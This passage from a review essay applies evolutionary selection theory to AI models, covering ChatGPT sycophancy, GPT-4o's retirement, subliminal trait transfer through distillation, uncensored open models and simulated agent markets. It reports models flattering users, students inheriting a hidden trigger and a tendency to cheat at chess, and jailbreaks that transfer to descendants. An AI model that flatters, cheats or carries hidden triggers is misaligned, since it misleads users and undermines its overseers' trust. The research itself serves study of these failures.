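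User approval therefore affected the model twice, first as a training signal and then as a reason to release the result. How this fits the Price equation depends on what counts as the individual. If each candidate version inside OpenAI is an individual, the company selected among them as a breeder would. The update belongs in the transmission term if the individual is ChatGPT as a product, because OpenAI changed a product that people were already using. Developers' changes can thus increase flattery as well as reduce it, especially when developers rely on user approval.

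The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guessed that this was "a New Coke phenomenon". Coca-Cola's 1985 recipe won taste tests, but many customers rejected it once it replaced the old one. OpenAI similarly said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. If The Decoder is right about the return visits, this explanation is incomplete, because a return visit is already a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up.

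OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and decided that personality problems could block a launch. But commercial pressure continued. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because the new, safer version was failing to connect with users. A related memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an OpenAI spokesperson defends the company's attention to return visits by saying that people come back to a useful product. This is fair, but people may also come back to a product that flatters them, and return visits alone can't be used to tell which is happening.

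### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model again, and GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February, about six months after the protest had brought it back. Programmers could still use it in their own software, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms.

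By the time of the announcement, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. If the 0.1% figure covers all users, it therefore understates the model's appeal. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

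According to OpenAI, the protest also affected later models. The company writes that the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which brought changes in personality, more support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

The protesters missed more than GPT-4o's flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found attachment to the model, such as a sense of companionship, in 27% (402). Other people had built their work around GPT-4o or objected to losing the choice to use it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a larger collection of about 57,000 posts and classed about 10% as mainly about users' rights and the governance of AI.

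Even so, user demand for warmth can also increase flattery, a correlated trait. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) cites earlier work finding that training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

The episode is also relevant to self-preservation, one of the traits on Hendrycks's list. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", and that one researcher warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. GPT-4o stayed available for six more months because its users campaigned for it, and it needed no drive to survive for this to happen.

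### Experiments on the preference for flattery

A company's A/B test compares whole versions of a chatbot, which differ in many ways, but an experiment can deliberately vary sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two such experiments. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

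In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified, and the others used one instructed to treat them as unjustified. On seven-point scales, people with the first version rated its answers 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher, an increase of 13%. They also felt 1.03 points more "in the right" and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply, and the results were similar.

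The live experiment had no neutral chatbot, and its critical version disapproved of every participant's behaviour, even though the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may therefore have disliked unfair criticism more than they liked flattery. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point, because the critical reply there matched an online forum's verdict on the same behaviour. All three experiments measured what people said they would do and did not track whether they used the chatbot again.

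*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no demand for extra flattery. The study's 1,500 participants made decisions about investing, sharing money and predicting share prices, among other things. Before some decisions they talked to an ordinary chatbot, and before others to one with an added instruction to make them feel confident in their initial leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument when that argument supported the user's leaning, and the added instruction raised the difference to 59 points.

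Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, a choice that had real consequences for some of them. These effects are tiny, and the last is only weakly significant, but all three favor the less sycophantic chatbot.

The two sets of results are compatible if people's approval rises with agreement up to a point and then falls. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level of sycophancy that users like best. If so, users would push sycophancy up in models below that level and down in models above it, which biologists call stabilising selection. The selection term would shrink towards zero as models clustered around that level.

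The subject of the conversation could also explain the difference. People may want frank advice about investments but reassurance about a quarrel with a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects when a person's self-image is at stake.

Votes on real answers give this second explanation some support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, examined three collections of human preferences that developers can use in training, to see how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one. One collection came from Chatbot Arena, the voting website whose ratings Lambert and Brand compared with adoption. There the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in the rest. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time.

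This preference is mild, and much of it is harmless, because people should prefer agreement when they are right. On contested questions, all three collections showed a stronger preference for agreement about morals and relationships than about facts. The collections differed when a user's claim about morals or relationships was invalid. In Chatbot Arena, the gap between the two percentages grew from 8.6 points overall to 23.4 on such claims. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic collection in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer, the gap on such claims was 3.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values, it was −2.3 points, so people slightly preferred correction. The traits a developer rewards therefore depend partly on which collection it uses for training.

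Sycophancy may have sources other than user approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before training on human feedback. One study found sycophancy at that stage, but a later check on OpenAI's models did not. To the extent that sycophancy comes from the text models are first trained on, users may sustain it without having created it.

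### Sycophancy across model generations

If users steadily rewarded flattery and developers did little about it, newer models should flatter more. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and ordered the results by release date. Every model offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy has risen only slightly since 2024, and the rise could be due to chance. Even if the rise is real and continues at the same rate, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more flattering chatbot.

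Sycophancy can vary considerably between generations of one company's models. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight Gemini models from three generations with 350 prompts that invited them to flatter the user or go along with something false or unethical. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic, the average score without protective instructions rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5, then fell back in generation 3.0. With all conditions combined, the best 3.0 model scored 1.42 and the 2.0 Flash model scored 1.43.

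Keough's judge was the same Gemini model that scored 1.42. A model from another company scored the answers as less sycophantic overall, so the Gemini judge was not unusually lenient. The human check was weak because the five raters were Keough, three members of his family and one other person. The rise and fall in scores within one model family is more credible than the exact scores.

Researchers cannot combine figures from different studies into a longer trend, because the studies measure sycophancy differently. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists measurements ranging from how often models repeat a user's false claims to how often they drop their first answer and adopt the user's. Results also vary with language and topic.

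A flat trend could mean that users have little desire for more flattery, or that developers are removing about as much flattery as users' approval adds. Conlon and Schwardmann also give a model with a few thousand users the same weight as one with hundreds of millions, so their average could stay flat even if people moved to more flattering models.

### Training sycophancy away

Developers can sometimes reduce sycophancy with a short instruction. In Keough's tests, prompts with demands for praise of the user's intellect or abilities drew the most flattery. Adding an instruction to put truth before agreement cut the average score on these prompts from 3.27 to 1.28.

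*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to train ten failures out of small open models. One failure was sycophancy, which the researchers defined as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and five of them worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw the model's scores on several tests before trying again.

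Nearly all the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own answers in which it had not given in to the user. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The agents beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures those researchers had addressed, although the 28 could not revise their ideas after seeing results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

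In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which matters more for the selection forecast. A developer who removed sycophancy this way and then trained on thumbs-up ratings might reintroduce it.

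In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 against all ten failures at once. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Any large developer could make such corrections, at least for failures it has decided to measure, but the trial doesn't show whether developers would want to correct a trait that brings users back.

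### Consumers as the selecting force

In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (March 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that a model "reproduces" when it pleases its customers, because their money pays for the next version. Selection by consumers favours usefulness but also sycophancy, and Cowen says both are already visible. He still considers the pressure relatively benign.

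Cowen argues from a contrast with sexual selection, in which a preference can spread even though it harms the person who holds it. A woman may prefer an unfaithful man who makes her unhappy, and the preference can spread because their sons are unfaithful too and father many children. Cowen sees nothing comparable in the market for AI, where a customer who is unhappy with a model won't buy the next one. His main exception is the military, which would select for obedience and effectiveness at killing. He thinks the danger there comes from bad or mistaken people giving the orders.

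The argument depends on customers noticing when a product harms them. Airline passengers, in Boudry and Friederich's example of a market that became safer, hear about crashes. Cheng and colleagues give reason to doubt that chatbot users will notice harm, because their participants preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to repair a relationship, and many described it as objective or fair. Someone who never apologises may lose a friend without connecting the loss to the chatbot's advice. The friend is harmed too, but doesn't choose which chatbot the other person uses.

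Evidence also supports Cowen's view. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy on tasks with a correct answer, even though it was sycophantic. It also drew people away from their initial leanings, although 82% of the experts surveyed had expected the opposite. Participants asked for AI advice mainly where they later found it useful. For many everyday decisions, then, customers reward what helps them. Consumer choice is least reliable in personal matters, where the harm comes later or falls on someone else.

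### Claims 3 and 4

Claim 3, that unwanted traits are among those that spread, has some support. People favour some sycophancy in personal advice, OpenAI released a more sycophantic model partly because users liked it, and users' attachment to GPT-4o kept it in use longer. But there is no sign that users want ever more flattery, and nobody has shown that more sycophantic models gain market share when price and ability are equal. These studies also offer no evidence that users reward models for deceiving evaluators or seeking power.

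For sycophancy, the evidence so far leans against claim 4, that developers' corrections are weaker than selection. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, Gemini's scores came back down, and models across the industry show no clear upward trend. But sycophancy is a trait that people can see and researchers know how to test. OpenAI released the April update when its release process had no test for sycophancy, and a subtler trait could spread for much longer before anyone thought to measure it.

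A few episodes cannot show how often correction fails. If the April update was the only one of GPT-4o's five major updates to go wrong, the observed failure rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. That range holds only if the five updates were independent and outsiders would have heard of any other failure. The April update became notorious because its flattery was blatant, and a smaller increase might have gone unreported.

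Claim 4 is also about the size of two forces, which a count of failures does not measure. Testing it would require a sycophancy score for each version, including those a company rejected, and a measure of the advantage each version gained with users. OpenAI's accounts of the April update contain neither figure.

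## Inheritance among fine-tuned open models

Inheritance is easier to study in open-weight models than in closed ones, because many people who publish derivatives on Hugging Face name the parent model. OpenAI does not publish the ancestry of its models, so outsiders cannot check what a new version of ChatGPT inherited from the old one.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Models on Hugging Face come with metadata labels for their licence, languages and task. Many derivatives also have labels for their parent model and the kind of modification. Linking each model to its named parent produces a family tree with a base model at the root. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) built such trees from all 1.86 million models then on the site.

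One of the trees starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members. The base model has 18 children, 5 fine-tuned and 13 compressed. Only two of the fine-tuned children had offspring, yet the tree spans five generations. A few lineages elsewhere on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

Some models have far more descendants than others. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that 52 of 4,121 base models account for 80% of all fine-tuned models. Longpre and colleagues find that models at least two rounds of modification from their origin get only 7% of downloads.

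When Laufer and colleagues compared relatives, they excluded merged models, which have more than one parent, so their families are not trees. They also excluded adapters and compressed versions, which seldom have descendants. This left 191,072 parent-child pairs and almost 120 million sibling pairs, from which they drew samples.

### Why siblings are more alike than parent and child

Laufer and colleagues compared models by counting how often each term appears in each model's metadata, giving rare terms more weight. Scores run from 0 for two models with no terms in common to 1 for two with the same mix of terms. Related models scored well above random pairs, but siblings were more like each other than like their parent. The general pattern also appeared with two other ways of comparing text, and when the researchers compared model cards (the documents that describe each model) instead of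 metadata.

Random mutation would produce the opposite result. Suppose that a label changes in a fraction $\mu$ of children, and that two siblings whose labels have both changed end up with the same new label with probability $c$. A child matches its parent with probability $1-\mu$. Two siblings match if neither has changed, or if both have changed in the same way:

$$P(\text{siblings match}) = (1-\mu)^2 + c\,\mu^2$$

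This is larger than $1-\mu$ only if $\mu > 1/(1+c)$. If changes were random among many possible labels, $c$ would be close to zero and almost every child would have to change. Even if all changed children got the same new label, more than half of the children would have to change. Small random mutations therefore cannot explain the result. Changes have to be frequent and mostly in the same direction, as Laufer and colleagues also conclude.

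On average, though, only 15% of children changed licence and 23% changed task. The sibling pattern must come from families where nearly all the children changed in the same way, from labels other than licence and task, or from both.

In the Price equation, a change that most children share belongs in the transmission term. The sibling result also makes family resemblance weaker evidence of inheritance than it looks. When two people fine-tune the same model with the same software, their models may share many labels that did not come from the parent.

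### Drifts in licences, languages and documentation

Licences drift from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to pass on the terms too. When derivatives of Gemma change licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Laufer and colleagues found a ranking of the 20 most common licences in which 84% of changes between them went in the same direction. They suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement, although some developers may not have read the parent model's licence.

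By contrast, Longpre and colleagues found that licences allowing any use were losing share of downloads, mainly to licences with rules on acceptable use. Makers of derivatives often drop restrictions, but most derivatives have few users, so a handful of popular models with restrictive licences can still dominate downloads.

Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents, and the changes are overwhelmingly towards English. Their model cards are about half as long as their parents', or roughly 5,000 characters shorter, and about 30% of derivatives have a card labelled as automatically generated.

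The study's main limitation is that it measures labels and documents rather than behaviour. A maker can change a licence without changing the weights, and a model labelled as English-only may still answer in French. Labels have no effect on how a model answers, which weakens Laufer and colleagues' analogy between metadata and DNA, since DNA helps to build an organism.

### Behaviour inherited through weights and training data

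A derivative starts with its parent's weights, so some of the parent's behaviour is likely to carry over, and weaknesses do. In 2025, Tan and colleagues found that prompts designed to break a pretrained model's safeguards work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed against unrelated models, as Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*.

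A model can also inherit traits from a model that is not its parent. Developers often train a "student" model on text written by a "teacher" model, a process called distillation. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that distillation can pass on traits that the text never mentions. They gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. Students trained on its answers came to prefer owls too. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter discarded the 23% to 38% of answers that broke the required format, and that the students trained on 10,000 of the rest.

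van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with new preferences and models. Their students learned from numbers that a simple classifier could hardly tell from an ordinary model's. The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a model from Mistral. Some Qwen students even became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

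More worrying traits can pass in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, gave teachers skills, a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat in a chess game they could not otherwise win. In each case, students picked up part of the trait from unrelated text or numbers.

| Teacher's trait | Student trained on the teacher's output | Comparison | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
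| Prefers Donald Trump | Mentions him in about 78% of answers | About 0.06% after training on an ordinary model's numbers | van der Weijden and colleagues |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | Does so for 23.5% of prompts with female names | 0.0% for prompts with male names | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Tries to cheat at chess | Tries in 58.3% of games | At most 7.3% after training on control teachers' numbers | Dubiński and colleagues |
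| Counts letters accurately | 59.8% of answers correct | 27.3% before training | Dubiński and colleagues |

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly requires teacher and student to have the same base model. The preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers acquires a similar shift and so favours owls too. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher, students picked up almost none of the trait. A different base model represents owls by a different direction, so training on the teacher's numbers doesn't make it favour owls.

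The same-base rule has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected pairs of better and worse answers that carried a hidden push towards sycophancy or misalignment, and these traits passed to different models. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that traits can also pass through the scores that one model gives another during reinforcement learning. This happened only in some settings, and the experimenters detected no transfer when they built the scoring model on a different base model.

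Subliminal learning also depends on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect vanished when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small adapter. Even with an adapter, it depended on the system prompt. In one test, students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%. Subliminal learning is therefore real but fragile, and a distilled model does not necessarily carry its teacher's hidden traits.

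Family trees omit this kind of inheritance if the parent label lists only the base model and not the teacher. Models are also more likely to share a base when most derivatives come from a few families. Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, although the family contains many base models.

### What happens over several generations

A trait that fades in each generation stays common only if selection favors it. Vo and colleagues measured this fading by repeating the owl experiment for ten generations. They fine-tuned a first teacher on text about owls, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers the teacher generated. Each later generation was another fresh copy trained on the previous model's numbers. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% in the first teacher to 55.6% in its students and 21.1% in the tenth generation. The unmodified base model never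 mentioned owls in 300 answers.

After the first step, the trait lost about 10% of its strength per generation. As long as such a lineage is rare, it would need about 11% more descendants per generation than its rivals to keep the population's average from falling. The rate of loss could be quite different in other lineages, because Vo and colleagues followed only three and chose two of them because a high share of their first teacher's output passed the filter.

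A model could also carry the trait without showing it in its output. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but the shift was still present in their internal activity. Adding the shift from one of these models to the base model made the base model mention owls even without a system prompt. Behavioural tests that use a single prompt can therefore miss an inherited trait.

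In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow as models are trained on their predecessors' answers. They gave each starting model one of seven traits, including sycophancy and misalignment, and repeatedly trained new models this way. The traits mostly held steady or faded. In one set of 270 trials that used documents instead of chat answers, only 12 showed a clear increase. Increases usually made the models less coherent.

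Roe and colleagues found that traits grew reliably in one setting, where they kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original. They meant this to represent a company that keeps updating a model on the preferences of users who have grown used to it. When they restarted from the original model each time, the growth mostly disappeared. A developer can therefore limit this build-up by going back to an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

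Models can also inherit related traits together. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used unrelated data to teach student models preferences for certain animals, cities and colours. In 75.3% of 900 tests, another preference, often a similar one, rose more in the student than the one the teacher had. If people selected models for one trait, correlated traits could change too.

### Models without safety training

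Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Some people remove this behaviour from open models and publish the modified versions. As a result, refusal is one of the few behaviours whose loss researchers have counted across Hugging Face.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 per original. New originals averaged about 89 a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month after that, when removing safety training had become easier. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier count that used different methods, found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000, or at most 1.7%. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

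These counts rest mainly on model names and descriptions, at least in 10a Labs' case, and 10a Labs did not measure its AI classifier's accuracy. But the labels do reflect behaviour to some extent. Sokhansanj (2025), a separate study that 10a Labs cites, found that models of this kind complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

It is not clear whether these models are gaining share. The number of new ones rose from 42 to 872 a month, growing about 14% a month, but the total number of models was growing too. Measuring their share would require monthly totals for all models, counted in the same way. Their share of downloads is also unclear. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in all, but there is no comparable total for all models. The average is also misleading, because only 7.9% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads.

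Without a figure for ordinary models of the same size and age, the 2.4 copies per original are not evidence of an advantage either. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so the number depends heavily on a few people and their semi-automated conversion systems. The number of programs that use such models may be a better sign of demand. 10a Labs found that developers published about 30 new programs a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. It classed a quarter of the 1,643 programs as explicitly malicious. Growth in programs sped up before the surge in new models, which 10a Labs links to easier installation.

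The choice of parent seems to follow general popularity. The share of these models and their copies that had a Chinese base rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in mid-2025, mostly because of Qwen. At about the same time, Qwen was becoming the leading parent of derivatives in general. 10a Labs attributes the rise to availability, not to a preference for Chinese models.

Removing safety training is a deliberate modification, so it belongs in the transmission term. Selection would come afterwards, if the modified models had more descendants than their siblings that still refuse harmful requests. Comparing siblings would be a fair test because they share a parent and are therefore similar in size and ability.

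### Reconstructing missing records

Naming a model's parent on Hugging Face is optional, and the site cannot verify what makers report. Ogawa and colleagues developed a method that reconstructs a family tree from the models themselves, using only the probabilities they assign to given pieces of text, without needing their weights.

Fine-tuning a model on a set of examples raises the probability it assigns to them, and its children inherit much of this increase. Suppose a model learned arithmetic, its child then learned to summarise, and its grandchild learned to translate. The grandchild would be better than its parent only at translation, but better than its grandparent at both summarising and translation.

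For each possible parent $f$ of a model $m$, Ogawa and colleagues measure the change in average log-probability on every task. They call the largest change $\delta_{(1)}$, the second largest $\delta_{(2)}$ and the lowest $\delta_{\min}$, and compute a score:

$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\left(\delta_{(2)},\, |\delta_{\min}|\right)$$

The score is high only if $m$ has improved at one task and hardly changed on the others, as expected of a true child. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

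Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 small trees they had made themselves, each with seven or nine models. It identified the right parent 74% of the time when they used the original training examples, and 55.8% of the time when they used similar examples that the models had not trained on. Random guessing would be right at most 17% of the time. The second result is impressive for so little information, but at that accuracy the method would still assign the wrong parent to almost half of the models, making any count of descendants unreliable.

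The method assumes that investigators have every model in the tree. If the child in the example were missing, the method would still give the grandchild a parent, and the finished tree would show no gap. This assumption is unsafe on Hugging Face, where people delete models. One of the three accounts that made most of the copies in 10a Labs' count has since disappeared from the site, along with its models. The method also assumes that investigators know which tasks the makers used and that each model has only one parent, which rules out merges.

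Researchers can compare the weights of open models directly. In Ogawa and colleagues' trees, this comparison found every link between parent and child but did not show which of the two was the parent. The method is less reliable when relatives are very similar. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025), predictions of ancestry from weights failed when siblings differed only in how long they had trained. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a claimed parent that uses both weights and behaviour. The test checks whether the change in weights between the two models accounts for the change in their knowledge, and it is meant to detect both hidden copying and false claims of parentage.

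### The missing dataset

On claim 1, laboratory experiments have shown that models with the same base can inherit preferences, skills and a tendency to cheat. It is still unknown how strongly behaviour passes down the family trees of models that people build outside the laboratory. On claim 3, models without safety training show that a trait many people would reject can multiply, but the counts don't show that it is spreading at the expense of models that refuse.

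Testing both claims would require a dataset that does not yet exist. It would contain results from the same behavioural tests for every model in many family trees, along with each model's number of descendants. Researchers could then measure inheritance by checking whether models that flatter users have children that do the same, and estimate the selection term by comparing how many children flattering models have with how many their less flattering siblings have. The tests would have to use several system prompts, because a trait may not appear under every prompt, and the dataset would have to record each model's teachers as well as its parents.

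Because 52 base models account for most fine-tuned models, such a project could cover much of the population by testing a sample from their families instead of millions of models. Hugging Face already hosts the weights and many of the parent labels, so most of the work would be running the tests.

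## Experiments that put populations of AI agents under selection

Experiments can provide the complete records that are missing for models in real use, because researchers create the whole population, decide what makes an agent fail, and record every parent and child. The simulated market experiment published by Pilgrim and colleagues in October 2026 separates selection from other causes more carefully than any other experiment so far.

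### A market for arithmetic

Each run started with 20 agents, all based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submitted an answer. Agents began with 1,000 units of an invented currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors cost nothing, but every token an agent wrote cost 1 unit. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's system prompt with some variation. The new agent inherited only this rewritten prompt.

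The agents had no information about the payment rule, no memory of earlier rounds and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Claude had no information about the market when it rewrote the prompts. No agent could therefore plan how to succeed, and any trend had to come from which prompts survived, how Claude rewrote them, or chance.

The neutral control had no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and new agents replaced them, each using a rewritten copy of a randomly chosen agent's prompt. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

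| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

The harsh payment rules help explain why these changes happened so quickly. To break even, an agent needed 80% accuracy when errors cost money, or no more than 100 tokens per answer when tokens did. An agent using the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents still lost money at the final average of 160 tokens, so token use might have fallen further with more rounds.

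The inherited material is English text, so anyone can read what spread. Prompts near the end of the runs included "Double-check your calculations" when errors cost money, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" when tokens cost money.

### Selection or biased rewriting

Accuracy also rose in the neutral control, although accurate agents had no advantage there. This rise was not statistically significant after correction for the researchers' 12 tests (p = 0.117), so it may have been chance. It may also reflect a bias in the rewriting, if Claude tends to produce more elaborate instructions than it was given. Such a bias belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

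Comparison with the control changes the estimated effect of selection in both markets. Where errors cost money, accuracy rose by 57 percentage points, but it also rose by 29 points in the control, so selection may explain only about half of the increase. Where tokens cost money, accuracy fell by 27 points and finished 57 points below the control. If rewriting does raise accuracy, selection also had to offset that increase, so the 27-point fall understates the effect of selection.

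Final accuracy differed significantly from the control in both markets, and so did token use in the market that charged for tokens. In the other market, token use rose, but the rise did not differ significantly from the control, so rewriting alone could have caused it.

The control replaced two agents per round. The market that charged for tokens replaced almost as many (1.99), but the market that fined errors replaced only 0.74, so it had fewer rewritings and less opportunity for a bias to build up. The control therefore probably overstates how much rewriting contributed to the rise in accuracy in the market that fined errors.

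### Why accuracy collapsed when only tokens had a price

Claude solves long multiplications more reliably when it writes out the steps, and the researchers had switched off the mode that lets it reason before answering. Agents that wrote less therefore made more mistakes. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across 1,751 agents. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral control, so the relationship comes from the model and not from selection.

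Accuracy and token use are thus correlated traits, and the Price equation shows how selection on one moves the other. Suppose that an agent's fitness depends only on the number of tokens $t$ it writes, so that $f = a - bt$ for some positive constants $a$ and $b$. The selection term for accuracy $z$ is then

$$\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) = -\frac{b}{\bar f}\,\operatorname{Cov}(t, z)$$

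Accuracy has no effect on fitness here. But agents that write more are also more accurate, so $\operatorname{Cov}(t,z)$ is positive and selection lowers accuracy. Predicting the side effects of an incentive would require knowing how the rewarded trait varies with every other trait that matters. Most of these links are unknown, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew about this one.

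Charging agents for errors as well as tokens might have prevented the collapse. The researchers suggest that experiment but did not run it. Their final averages allow a rough estimate of the fine required. An agent that writes 443 tokens and is right 94% of the time spends 283 units more per answer than one that writes 160 tokens and is right 10% of the time, but makes 84 fewer errors per 100 answers. Careful work is therefore more profitable if the fine for an error exceeds 283 ÷ 0.84, or about 337 units. A real customer could impose such a fine only by checking the answers, and in many kinds of work nobody can or does.

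Charging for tokens also eliminated most lineages. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. Chance alone reduced the control from 20 founding lineages to 6.7 on average. The two conditions replaced agents at almost the same rate, so selection is the likely reason the number fell further, to 1.3, when tokens were charged for. A founder whose prompt happened to discourage written working could survive while the others went bankrupt, and any unrelated quirks in its prompt could then have spread too.

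The final agents were cheap to run but nearly useless to anyone who needed a correct answer. Pilgrim and colleagues say this resembles selfishness in Hendrycks's sense. The comparison is fair, but the result depended on a buyer who paid for any answer, right or wrong. The experiment used one model and one task, and the researchers had adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot. It shows that a market can select for a harmful trait that no one rewarded, but not that this is common.

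### Cooperation over ten generations

An earlier experiment tested whether agents would learn to help one another. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a "donor game". Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents are paired at random, and one member of each pair may give some of its units to the other, which receives double the amount. All the agents get richer if they all give, but each one does better by keeping its own units and accepting gifts from others.

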